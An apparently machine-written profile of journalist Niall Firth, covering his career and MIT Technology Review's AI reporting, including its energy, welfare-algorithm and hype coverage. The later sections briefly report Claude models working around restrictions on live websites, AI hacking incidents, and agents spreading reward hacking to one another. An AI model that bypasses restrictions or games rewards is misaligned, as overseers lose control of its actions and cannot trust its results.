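# Niall Firth: career and AI coverage at MIT Technology Review

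## From MailOnline and New Scientist to executive editor

Niall Firth is a London-based technology journalist and the executive editor, newsroom, of MIT Technology Review, an American magazine about new technologies and their effects on business, politics and society. He oversees its online journalism and manages its reporters. He took the post in August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has held it throughout the AI boom that followed. Before that, he was an editor at MailOnline and New Scientist in Britain, and then held two other posts at MIT Technology Review.

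The magazine began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1899, and MIT still owns it through a nonprofit company. Its editors describe their purpose in *Our mission* as making technology "a greater force for good" by helping people make better-informed decisions about it. The masthead, which lists the staff and their titles, includes a notice that MIT does not always share the views in the magazine.

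### MailOnline and New Scientist

Firth's earliest known employer is MailOnline, the website of the Daily Mail, a mass-market British newspaper. *Firth named executive editor, newsroom of MIT Tech Review* (Roush, 2022), a short notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, lists him as science editor and assistant news editor there. In his first-person staff profile, MIT Technology Review's *Niall Firth*, he gives his title as "Science & Tech Editor". The two accounts may well be compatible, since "science editor" and "Science & Tech Editor" are plausibly the same job, and assistant news editor a separate one that Firth left out of a three-line profile. Neither source gives dates, so the length of his time at MailOnline is unknown.

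From there he went to New Scientist, a weekly popular science magazine published from London since 1956, where he was technology editor and chief news editor. His profile lists chief news editor as his job before joining MIT Technology Review, which suggests that he was technology editor first, though he doesn't state the order explicitly. The dates of these jobs are missing too. The Open Notebook's *Niall Firth*, an undated entry in a directory of science journalists, credits him with more than ten years' experience in work including investigative reporting, feature writing and editing, which is too general to date any single job.

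Two other people who shaped MIT Technology Review's coverage had held similar jobs at New Scientist. Michael Reilly, who was the executive editor above Firth for some years, had been its senior technology editor. Will Douglas Heaven, the senior editor for AI, had been its chief technology editor, according to MIT Technology Review's *Will Douglas Heaven*; he also has a doctorate in computer science. They may have been hired through a shared network, but without dates for Firth's or Heaven's time at New Scientist, it is impossible to tell whether any of the three overlapped in London. Reilly had already moved to MIT Technology Review by January 2016.

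### News editor in London

Firth was writing for MIT Technology Review by 28 May 2019, the date of the oldest article in the magazine's list of his stories. He may have started writing for it or joined its staff earlier, because the list holds exactly ten articles and may show only his most recent. He published another article on each of the next three days, which would also fit a first week at the magazine.

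Nine of the ten articles went online before eight in the morning on the US East Coast, which is late morning or lunchtime in London. The tenth, on a drone attack in Saudi Arabia, came out on a Sunday. With an editor in London, an American publication can react to the day's news before most of its staff start work, and Firth seems to have written some of this early coverage himself, in short signed pieces.

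Writing was a small part of the work, though. As news editor he oversaw the magazine's online news and managed its newsletters. His profile gives that title above a list of articles, the latest dated 11 November 2019, so he was news editor in late 2019 or soon afterwards. He worked under Reilly, the executive editor, and Gideon Lichfield, the editor in chief. According to MIT Technology Review's *Gideon Lichfield*, Lichfield had joined the magazine in December 2017 after 16 years at The Economist and a spell as a founding editor of the business site Quartz.

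Two staff lists from the Lichfield years show the same three men in the same posts. The earlier one, MIT Technology Review's *Our Team*, is undated and omits Amy Nordrum, who joined as a commissioning editor in July 2020. The later one includes her, so Firth was still news editor that summer or later. Both lists have two people covering AI full time, Heaven and the senior reporter Karen Hao. Both also include Charlotte Jee, then a news reporter, who now has Firth's old job as news editor.

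Firth became editorial director of digital sometime between July 2020 and August 2022. Nobody seems to have announced the promotion publicly, and without a more exact date it is unclear whether Lichfield or Lichfield's successor promoted him.

### New leadership in 2021 and 2022

That successor was Mat Honan. MIT Technology Review announced his hiring on 19 July 2021, and he was to start on 17 August, as Roush reported in *MIT Tech Review hires Honan as editor in chief* (2021). Honan came from BuzzFeed News, where he was an executive editor, launched the technology desk and the San Francisco bureau, and led teams that won awards including a Pulitzer Prize in 2021. Earlier he had been a columnist and senior writer at the technology magazine WIRED. As editor in chief, he would be responsible for the website, podcasts, newsletters and print magazine, as well as any new formats the company was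 developing.

Reilly stayed for about a year under Honan, leading the editorial team and directing its coverage across all areas of emerging technology. *Protocol hires MIT Tech's Reilly as editorial director* (Roush, 2022) reported on 14 July 2022 that he was leaving for Protocol, a technology news site. The trade site that published Roush's article reported Firth's promotion to executive editor, newsroom, on 17 August 2022.

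The timing suggests that Firth replaced Reilly, but the notice of Firth's promotion does not mention Reilly. The job has also changed since Lichfield's time, when staff lists showed one executive editor. The magazine now has two, Firth for the newsroom and Nordrum for operations. The date of Nordrum's promotion is not documented, so the role may have been split when Reilly left or in a later reshuffle.

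It is also unclear how much Firth's own work changed. Roush wrote that Firth's previous post, editorial director of digital, involved overseeing "all of our online journalism" and managing the reporting team. The word "our" shows that the sentence came from the magazine's own biography of Firth. MIT Technology Review's *Niall Firth*, the speaker biography for its 2026 EmTech AI conference, now uses the same wording for his duties as executive editor. Either the promotion raised his rank and left the job much as it was, or someone changed the title in a stock biography and kept the rest. In either case, he was probably already running the online newsroom before August 2022, so that date is a poor starting point for tracing his influence over its coverage.

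ChatGPT came out that November. It is an example of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. It runs on a large language model, a generative AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Firth had just taken charge of MIT Technology Review's newsroom, which already had an AI desk and had published investigations of AI under Honan.

### How Honan, Firth and Nordrum divide the work

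The best evidence for Firth's present title is the most recent masthead available, in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026), the January/February issue. It lists Honan first, then Nordrum as executive editor, operations, then Firth as executive editor, newsroom. The biographies on the magazine's event pages are less useful for dating because they change after the events. MIT Technology Review's *Niall Firth*, a speaker page for a 2021 event, gives the title he received in 2022. SXSW's *Niall Firth*, a biography for the 2025 festival in Texas, matches the masthead.

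Honan decides what sort of publication MIT Technology Review should be, across every format. Firth runs the daily online journalism and manages its reporters. According to MIT Technology Review's *Amy Nordrum*, Nordrum coordinates two annual lists, 10 Breakthrough Technologies and Innovators Under 35, and oversees freelance contributions, the fellowship programme, the engagement team and copy flow (the route an article takes through editing to publication).

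These jobs overlap more than their titles suggest. A freelance investigation of an AI company that runs on the website would seem to fall under both executive editors. Amanda Silverman, the features and investigations editor, might also handle it, as might Adam Rogers, the interim director of print, if it also ran in the magazine. A masthead lists titles but not reporting lines, so it doesn't show who commissioned a given article, who edited it, or who gave it final approval.

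The 2026 masthead lists three people covering AI: Heaven as senior editor, James O'Donnell as senior reporter for AI and hardware, and Grace Huckins as a reporter on AI. The lists from Lichfield's time had two. That is a smaller increase than one might expect given how much AI has grown since, though freelancers and reporters on other beats also produce a good deal of the AI coverage. O'Donnell and Huckins presumably belong to the reporting team that Firth manages. Heaven is an editor, and it is not public whether he reports to Firth or directly to Honan. The two have appeared together on a panel organised by the MIT Club of Great Britain. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *The future of AI* billed Firth as moderator, with Heaven and Melissa Heikkilä, then the senior AI reporter, on the panel.

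Much less is on record about Firth and Honan as a pair. Their jobs overlap because Honan's remit includes the website that Firth oversees, and they have worked at the same magazine since August 2021. Firth is in London, while Honan, according to MIT Technology Review's *Mat Honan*, lives in San Francisco, which is normally eight hours behind. Neither man's official biography mentions the other. Firth probably has a good deal of day-to-day freedom, but this is a guess based on their locations and job titles.

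In his letter opening the January/February 2026 issue, Honan set out the attitude he wants the magazine to take. He argued that technology can be a force for good and also "an enormous factory for hype", and said that his staff try to approach it with "curious skepticism". Firth's newsroom works under that editorial line, but Honan's letter is not evidence of what Firth thinks about AI.

### The newsletters

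Newsletters were the only product Firth described as his responsibility in the profile he wrote as news editor. They have since become one of the main ways the magazine's AI reporting reaches readers.

In late 2022, a few months after his promotion, the magazine launched five weekly newsletters, each by a reporter on a single beat. Heikkilä wrote The Algorithm, the Monday newsletter on AI. The others covered China, climate and energy, health, and technology policy. Within a year or so the five had "almost 400,000 subscribed readers" between them, according to MIT Technology Review (2023) in an entry for the Online Journalism Awards. It is unclear whether a person who takes three of the newsletters is counted once or three times.

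The line-up had changed by 2025, when MIT Technology Review (2025) gave more detailed numbers in its entry for the same awards. The largest newsletter is The Download, which Rhiannon Williams writes. It goes out to nearly 250,000 people every weekday at 8 a.m. Eastern time, with short summaries of the magazine's new stories followed by links to technology news from elsewhere. Its open rate was 38%, which means roughly 95,000 recipients opened it each day. The Algorithm, which O'Donnell had by then taken over from Heikkilä, had a higher average open rate of 44%, but the entry doesn't give its subscriber total.

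The magazine reported these figures itself, in an award entry. Open rates also tend to be inflated, because some email programs load a message's images automatically and the sender's software counts that as an opening. The comparison between the two newsletters is probably still sound, since both are affected in the same way, and it suggests that people who sign up for AI news are a little keener than the general readership.

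Honan himself writes one of the newsletters, The Debrief, which goes out on Fridays, as the technology policy newsletter did in 2023. It gives his personal take on the week's biggest technology stories, including ones that rival publications broke. His letter at the front of the print magazine has the same title. The 2025 entry also featured Intro to AI, a five-part series in which the AI reporters explained what the technology can and cannot do. The magazine said the series was popular enough to prompt more explanatory reporting on the subject.

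It is unclear how much of this Firth still manages. His current biography no longer mentions newsletters, although its phrase "all of our online journalism" would naturally include them. Honan's brief explicitly includes them, and Nordrum oversees the engagement team, whose work may well involve them too. The beat newsletters began under Firth, and reporters he manages write most of them, so he probably still has some role. It is not documented whether he came up with the idea for The Algorithm or edits it each week.

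## The newsroom's AI coverage since 2021

In May 2023, nine months after Firth became executive editor, Will Douglas Heaven interviewed Geoffrey Hinton for MIT Technology Review. Hinton is a computer scientist who spent decades developing neural networks, the brain-inspired software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He had just left Google so that he could speak publicly about the technology's dangers. Until recently he had not expected such systems to overtake people any time soon, but he said he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought they were very close to doing so, and he asked, "How do we survive that?" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

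Hinton had long regarded artificial neural networks as a poor imitation of the brain, but two things changed his mind. A large language model has far fewer connections than a brain, perhaps a trillion against 100 trillion, yet it holds much more general knowledge than any one person. This suggested to him that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. Digital models can also run as many identical copies, which can immediately share whatever one of them learns, while people have to teach each other slowly, by talking.

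Heaven reported Hinton's fears at length. Hinton worried that people would use such machines to win wars or elections, and that a machine able to set its own intermediate goals might decide that getting more power was a useful one. Heaven also quoted Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun agreed that machines would become smarter than people but disagreed that this would lead them to dominate people. The article didn't settle the argument, which seems right because the comparison with the brain is only suggestive.

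In October 2022, Charlotte Jee wrote a feature on software that imitates dead relatives. A company called HereAfter AI interviewed her living parents and built voice assistants from the recordings, and Jee then tried talking to the assistants. The feature won a 2023 award from the Association of British Science Writers. Firth has no known editing credit on Jee's feature or on Heaven's interview.

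### Power Hungry

*Power Hungry*, a package on AI and energy, came out in May 2025. Its main article, by James O'Donnell and the climate reporter Casey Crownhart, took six months. They wanted to know how much energy a single request to an AI model uses, which the leading companies were not disclosing.

Crownhart and O'Donnell could not measure ChatGPT's electricity use, because nobody outside OpenAI can. Instead, they worked with researchers who ran open models, which anyone can download, on known hardware and recorded the electricity the chips drew. They then doubled the readings to allow for cooling and other data centre equipment. According to Futurism, a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, used about 57 joules per text response at the chip, or 114 after doubling. A much larger model used 3,353 joules, or 6,706 after doubling.

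The table gives the full estimates, with watt-hours added for comparison with a household bill.

| Request | Joules | Watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Text, small model | 114 | 0.03 |
| Text, large model | 6,706 | 1.9 |
| One image | 2,282 | 0.6 |
| Five-second video | 3,400,000 | 940 |

Generating an image uses less energy than generating an answer with the largest text model. Model size affects energy use more than medium does, and image models are often fairly small. Video uses far more energy. TechRadar's *You'll be as annoyed as me when you learn how much energy* compared generating a five-second clip to running a microwave for over an hour.

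The doubling is a rule of thumb, and the models were not the ones most people use. In its entry for the 2026 Online Journalism Awards, on the Online News Association's page *Power Hungry*, the magazine wrote that OpenAI and Google later "validated" its conclusions by releasing figures in line with them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours in June 2025, and that August Google put a median text prompt to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours. Both figures fall within the magazine's range for text, but "validated" is too strong a word because the top of that range is nearly 60 times the bottom. The disclosures show only that the text estimates were of the right order of magnitude. The companies have released nothing comparable that supports the video figure, which is the one that made headlines.

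It is also hard to tell whether the article prompted the disclosures, because the companies were under pressure from many other people by then. In its press release, MIT Technology Review (2026) adds the French company Mistral to the list and mentions water as well as energy, but says only that the companies published "following the story's release".

The sharpest published criticism concerned the framing. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Masley welcomed the numbers as a real addition to a short list of estimates but called some of the presentation "super misleading". In the article's worked example, Crownhart and O'Donnell imagined someone who asks 15 questions, makes ten attempts at an image and three at a short video, and calculated a total of about 2.9 kilowatt-hours. The three videos account for more than 98% of that, so a reader who only types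 questions could easily be misled about their own energy use.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that such discussions lump together everything called AI. He cited a passage that describes AI as changing everything starting in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The distinction matters because the article moves from single prompts to national electricity demand, and much of the computing in those national totals is unrelated to chatbots. Neither reporter seems to have answered the two critics publicly.

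The work was a finalist for the 2026 National Magazine Award in reporting, alongside entries from Bloomberg Businessweek and The Guardian, according to the American Society of Magazine Editors' *Reporting* (2026). The Atavist won, according to the society's *ASME Announces National Magazine Awards 2026 Winners* (2026). The Online News Association's *Congratulations to the finalists of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards* (2026) lists the work as one of three finalists for technology reporting by a medium-sized newsroom, with WIRED and ProPublica.

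Neither the press release nor the awards entry names Firth, but the entry does mention Honan, who joined the reporters for an online subscriber event. The magazine was still covering the subject in its January/February 2026 issue, when it again used the words "Power hungry" on the cover, this time to ask whether nuclear power could arrive in time for the data centres.

### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

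A month after *Power Hungry*, the magazine published *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation into software that selects which welfare applicants officials should check. Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review reported it with Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun of Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, in partnership with the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Most earlier reporting on these systems had covered the worst cases, where bad design explained most of the harm. Amsterdam had tried hard to build a fair system, so its failure is better evidence about whether one is possible.

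The city's model, Smart Check, gave each application a risk score, and officials would investigate those it marked as high-risk. It used 15 characteristics of the applicant, including previous applications for benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* also lists family composition and income. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, along with postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic background. They chose a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that officials could see what had raised a score.

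Smart Check's developers left out nationality, but the model's results could still differ by nationality because it was trained on past investigations and other characteristics can, in combination, carry much the same information. To test for bias, the developers compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups, marking them for investigation when their applications turned out to be fine. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers then reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less, and the gap on nationality shrank.

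In 2023 the city tried the revised model on real applications, and the bias returned in a different form. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city's caseworkers had, without being clearly better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. The second result is arguably more damaging, because a city might accept some bias in a tool that spared most applicants an investigation. Amsterdam dropped the system. *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), a summary of the reporting project, asks whether a risk assessment algorithm can "ever really be fair".

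One pilot in one city can't answer that, but it does show that a correction that works on old cases may fail on new ones, and that evening out one group's error rate can disturb another's. Reweighting also could not meet the objection of a council representing the city's benefit recipients, which had opposed the project from early on and thought the city should not be scoring its poorest residents for suspicion at all. The later research described by the Max Planck Society, which used Smart Check as its example, points the same way. It found that offering benefit recipients a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in such systems only slightly.

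The investigation came out after the city had abandoned Smart Check, so it can't have caused that decision. Firth has no known credit on the investigation.

### Hype Correction

By late 2025 the magazine's writing about advanced AI had become more skeptical than the Hinton interview. That October, Heaven wrote an essay comparing the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a conspiracy theory. AGI is a hypothetical AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. On 15 December the newsroom published *Hype Correction*, a package arguing that expectations of AI needed resetting.

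Heaven opened it with MIT Technology Review's *The great AI hype correction of 2025* (2025), which offered four ways to think about the year. He argued that large language models are not the whole of AI, and that it had become clear they were not the doorway to AGI. He also wrote that businesses were finding AI was no quick fix, that there might well be a bubble, though it was unclear what kind, and that ChatGPT was neither the beginning of the technology nor the end. The Online News Association's *Hype Correction*, which carries the magazine's awards entry, quotes Heaven's central question: "When the wow factor is gone, what's left?"

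The other writers each took one subject. Edd Gent spoke to more than 30 people about AI coding tools and found developers divided over whether the tools helped. In a trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI can do, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer. Michelle Kim examined the prediction that AI would replace lawyers because it could pass the bar exam, and concluded that it would not replace them yet and might never do so. Alex Heath explained what people mean by an AI bubble, drawing on his access to Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. O'Donnell used Altman's public statements to trace his part in the hype.

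For his contribution, Garrison Lovely interviewed researchers who fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic. A disappointing year had led some of them to expect it a little later, but they were not much less worried. The awards entry leaves out this article, which is a pity, because it kept the package from implying that slower progress would remove the danger.

*Hype Correction* was a finalist in the category for AI reporting by a medium-sized newsroom. *Congratulations to the Winners of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards* (McGregor, 2026) lists two joint winners in that category, Hearst Connecticut Media Group and The Verge. The awards entry for *Hype Correction* names the reporters but no editor, so it does not show what part, if any, Firth had in the package.

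### Hype Correction against the events of 2026

Heaven's essay has held up worst on progress. JL (2025), introducing it on a blog, took it to mean that AI's potential "is not currently being realized and it may take awhile to emerge". In mathematics, that potential emerged within a few months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted on his blog that month that both proofs are in a form that proof-checking software can verify.

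None of this settles whether language models lead to AGI, which partly depends on the definition of AGI. But it is no longer reasonable to treat the answer as clear, and the wow factor is plainly still there. In fairness to Heaven, he had also written that ChatGPT would not be the end of the story.

Gent's article was right about the tools developers had in 2025. The METR trial used models from early that year, though, and AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The magazine itself put generative coding on its list of breakthrough technologies for 2026, a month after *Hype Correction*. Gent's point that the tools perform unevenly still holds. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would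 take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

The package has held up better on jobs. HRD America reported in December 2026 that US unemployment had been 4.0% in November. Goldman Sachs figures published by Fortune the same month counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023, a small number for a workforce of roughly 170 million. The bank does see AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Kim's "maybe not ever" was a guess about models that did not exist yet, so a year of low unemployment can't show whether it was a good one.

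Whether AI is a bubble is still an open question. Demand is real. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. But the same filing showed an operating loss and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, which make sense only if growth continues for years. A bubble in Heath's sense could burst even if the technology works exactly as its makers promised.

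The best support for *Hype Correction* comes from the economy outside the technology industry. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that the chief economist at Apollo Global, an investment firm, sees no financial payoff for American companies outside tech and no sign of faster productivity growth. This is one economist's reading, and firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. Still, the economist's view is close to what Heaven meant when he wrote that AI was no quick fix.

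The case for disappointing returns from AI is stronger without one popular piece of evidence, a 2025 MIT study that reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Heaven cited the study but handled it more carefully than most, noting that it missed the many employees who were using chatbots on their own accounts. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) called the finding a "myth" and complained that dozens of outlets had repeated it, which helped set off a fall in technology shares.

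### AI risk and misbehaviour in 2026

The newsroom has continued to separate hype from substance in the AI Hype Index, a regular feature on what people currently overrate and underrate. The format is light and better suited to capturing the current mood than to weighing evidence. According to AInauten News' *The AI Hype Index* (2026), the July 2026 edition had the theme "unsexy AI" and included the robotics company 1X. The September edition was about cheating.

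A more combative opinion column came out in September 2026, after a summer of hacking incidents and mathematical announcements. It was written by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily M. Bender, both longstanding critics of the AI industry. They are outside contributors, so the column is not evidence of the newsroom's views or Firth's. In its Japanese edition, *「超知能」近づく*, Gebru and Bender (2026) objected to the phrase "rogue models", arguing that it shifts blame from a company to its product.

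InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026) summarises Gebru and Bender's case in more detail. Anthropic and Meta had reported hacking cases with their own models after a similar incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Gebru and Bender cited security experts who blamed the hacking on OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions rather than on models acting on their own. They also reported that experts at first admired the mathematical results OpenAI announced for its Astra chatbot, then found them less original than they had seemed, and that some accused the company of plagiarism. They added that mathematics and programming suit AI companies because a computer can check the answers.

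That last observation is correct, but it weakens their case. A computer-checkable proof is about the hardest kind of AI result to dismiss as hype, and the strongest ones appeared within weeks of the column. The complaints about credit are separate and may well be justified, since a correct proof can still use other people's work without credit.

Their argument about responsibility is stronger, but it presents a false choice. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic had given the models live internet access, which it later suspended for all its internal evaluations. The company was responsible for the set-up, as Gebru and Bender would insist, but the models also did something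 nobody had asked them to do. Better security would limit the damage but wouldn't explain why it happened.

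## Firth's own articles and public comments on AI

Firth seldom writes about AI himself. His two substantial articles on it, both from 2024, are about computer-controlled characters that run on large language models. He has talked about AI more often, mostly at conferences, and he gave his clearest opinions on regulation in an April 2026 interview.

His first AI stories for the magazine were news items from 2019. On 31 May he covered a DeepMind system that used teamwork to beat people at a first-person shooter. On 11 November he reported that New York's financial regulator was investigating claims that Apple Card gave women lower credit limits. In 2021 the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. The other eight items on MIT Technology Review's list of his stories are about satellites, social media, energy and other general technology news, so he doesn't seem to have been an AI specialist.

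### Video game characters without scripts

*How generative AI could reinvent what it means to play* (Firth, 2024) opens with Firth's time as a cowboy in Red Dead Redemption 2, a game whose western towns are filled with computer-controlled nonplayer characters (NPCs). He enjoyed himself, but after a while the characters' repetitive chat reminded him that it was only a game.

Most NPCs use a dialogue tree. Writers draft every line in advance and arrange them in branches, and the player's choices determine which branch comes next. For a character driven by a large language model, the developer writes a description of the character instead, and the model generates each reply from that description and what the player just said. The player can therefore say anything, but the developer can't check every reply beforehand.

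Inworld AI, the company Firth describes in most detail, sells tools for making such characters. A developer describes a character's motives and backstory, sets sliders for traits such as introversion or confidence, and adds examples of how the character talks. Other settings limit what the character knows, so that a medieval knight doesn't mention Taylor Swift, and stop the conversation from drifting too far from the plot. In March 2024 Inworld showed a detective game made with the chip company Nvidia and a voice-driven demo made with the games publisher Ubisoft. No big-budget game had used Inworld's technology yet. Players had already connected ChatGPT to the fantasy game Skyrim, but the results were slightly disappointing because the characters were stilted and slow to reply.

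Hidden Door, another startup, gives the model less freedom. It makes text adventures based on classic stories, combining a language model with familiar plot devices and a database of words and phrases that its staff have annotated. Each session lasts 20 to 40 minutes. Firth watched the company's chief executive, Hilary Mason, play a character who broke into a hospital and tried to hack a server, while the system wrote new scenes and objects in response to her play.

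Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who also has a games startup, doubted that endless material would be worth having. "The more content you generate, the more boring it might be," he told Firth. He still thought a fully generative game could be very good if players changed their idea of what a game is. The game designer Mike Cook said that players who can say anything have to think of something interesting to say, and that when they are tired they will end up reading bad fiction they wrote themselves.

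Firth's example of the problem was No Man's Sky, a 2016 space game with a practically endless supply of computer-generated planets, which many players found dull. The game is a decent test of Togelius's worry, though it generated planets rather than conversations. Its reputation recovered after its makers added more structure, which suggests that generated material works best inside something a person has designed, roughly the approach Hidden Door takes.

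Game writers had been harsher a few months earlier. In an issue of Edge magazine carried by Readly (2024), the designer Meghna Jayanth called Nvidia's demo an "expensive, energy-hungry solution to a problem that doesn't exist". Rami Ismail, a games consultant, thought generative AI would make characters say more without making them more interesting. Developers have continued to pursue the idea despite these objections. Maher, in *Humans Still Rule... For Now*, describes Fabula Rasa, a virtual reality game with unscripted conversation for every character, which debuted at the SXSW festival in 2026.

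Firth also considered the risks if the characters became convincing. He warned that an immersive world without an end "could be dangerously addictive", and noted that some chatbot users had already lost days to talking with their creations. Firth leaves open a question from Frank Lantz, a game designer, who asked what it would mean for a player to torture a character that seemed conscious and begged for its life.

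The following week Firth wrote about the subject again in The Algorithm. *My colleagues turned me into an AI-powered NPC. I hate him* (2024) describes his conversations with King Fiall of Nirth, a character his colleagues had based on him using Inworld's tools. He found the king about as unpleasant as any character he had met. He also discussed the games article with Allison Arieff, an editorial director at MIT Technology Review, in a subscriber event called *The Future of AI Games*.

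### Project Sid and its Minecraft villages

The games article included an experiment called Smallville, in which Joon Sung Park of Stanford University and colleagues put 25 AI characters in a simulated town. The researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's Day party, and it sent out invitations. Other characters asked each other on dates, and the guests arrived at the right time. In November 2024 Firth wrote about a similar but much larger experiment, Project Sid, in *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own*. The startup Altera had placed groups of AI agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things.

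*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that each agent has ten modules, for tasks such as memory, speech, setting goals and judging what others feel. The modules run at the same time and share one record of the agent's situation, so that slow planning doesn't hold up a quick reaction. But they can contradict each other. If another agent asks for a pickaxe, the speech module may promise one while the action module sends the agent off exploring. To address this, Altera built a central controller that receives a filtered summary, makes one high-level decision and passes it to the other modules.

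Another module compares what an agent expected to happen with what happened. Without this check, an agent that claims to be eating a bagel may later treat the bagel as real and stop looking for food. Agents with the full design collected an average of 17 different items in half an hour, and the best collected 30 to 40, about as many as a person with some Minecraft experience.

For the experiment on jobs, Ahn and colleagues put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes. All had the same personality and the same goal, to survive and create an efficient village, but they settled into different roles, including farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith, and mostly kept them. Their actions matched their roles, with farmers gathering seeds and guards making fences. When the researchers removed the module for tracking other agents, the roles became more alike and no longer lasted.

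This is the best evidence in the paper for emergent behaviour, meaning a pattern in the group that nobody programmed into its members, but the emergence is modest. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to pick a subgoal and a summary of what everyone else was doing. The agents' memories also listed farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore, and the human writing used to train the model contains many villages with farmers and miners. How the agents divided the work depended on interaction, but the jobs probably came from the prompt and the training text.

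Altera's researchers directed the tax experiment much more closely. They gave 25 agents a constitution with a 20% tax, payable into community chests at regular intervals. Three more agents campaigned for or against taxes, and another ran the vote. Halfway through the 20-minute run, the constitution changed to reflect the result. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% of an agent's possessions to 9%. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments stayed the same despite the campaigning, so the agents were following the written rule.

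However, the sample instructions for an anti-tax campaigner already included the belief that the rate should be "around 5-10%", so the rate the agents voted for came from the researchers' prompt. The result does show that one agent's opinion can affect what the others do through conversation and a vote, but people designed the tax, the voting system and the campaign.

The religion was Pastafarianism, a parody faith devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In a run with 500 agents, 20 began as priests in one town, with instructions to convert as many others as possible. Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert once it used the term "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it mentioned only pasta or spaghetti. Both groups grew for more than two hours as priests and converts travelled between towns.

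The count was almost bound to rise, because an agent could move up from unconverted to convert but never back down, and one that mentioned the Spaghetti Monster only to reject it would also have counted. The experiment shows that talk about a subject spreads when some agents keep raising it, but not that the others believed anything or behaved differently.

Other topics spread without priests. Agents in a town called Woodhaven often talked about the environment, pranks were popular in Clearwater, and towns produced more shared themes per agent than the countryside did. This is closer to Firth's headline, but all the results on culture come from that single 500-agent run. Altera also tried running more than 1,000 agents, but this overloaded the game server and made some of them intermittently unresponsive.

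Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained on human knowledge can't show how democracy or money would arise from nothing. BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* also reports that groups fell into endless loops of polite agreement, and that the developers had to add mechanisms to break them. "All on their own" therefore fairly describes how the agents shared out jobs, but is misleading for the taxes and the religion.

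Later work on groups of agents has measured this sort of influence more carefully. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid found that 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

In 2025 Firth wrote a guide to helping relatives who believe conspiracy theories. It isn't about AI, but as in the games article, he started from a situation readers might recognise and wrote for the person who has to deal with it, in this case the worried relative.

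### Conference talks

MIT Technology Review listed Firth on the programme of its 2021 EmTech Digital conference for a session called "Profit Needs, News Feeds, and Ethics Please" and several classes on AI and physics. There is no public account of what he said there. His later talks at SXSW are better documented because audience members wrote about them.

In March 2025 Firth presented MIT Technology Review's ten breakthrough technologies of the year. He told the audience that the magazine's business was "turning facts into understanding", according to eWeek's *MIT's Top 10 Breakthrough Tech for 2025* (2025). Generative AI search, which answers a question directly instead of listing links, was on the list because it "represents the biggest change in decades" to something everybody does daily. AI agents narrowly missed the list. Above the Law's *MIT Reveals 2025 Breakthrough Tech At SXSW* (2025)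 reports that Firth thought they weren't ready, and that gains from large models were levelling off while small models improved. Filene's *Thinking Forward SXSW 2025 Key Takeaways for Credit Unions* (2025) also reports his argument that bigger isn't always better.

Firth's view of agents was reasonable at the time but dated quickly. Within about a year, the magazine had listed teams of cooperating agents among the most important things in AI. His remark about large models has held up worse, since the mathematical proofs of late 2026 came from the biggest AI companies, not from makers of small specialised models. But the only record of the remark is a lawyer's paraphrase, and he may have meant only that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains.

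Firth's talk at SXSW in 2026 was mostly about AI. Maher, who runs an advertising agency and attended the talk, recalls him describing AI coding tools as a permanent change to software development. He also covered mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and repeated the comparison from *Power Hungry* between a five-second AI video and an hour of microwave use.

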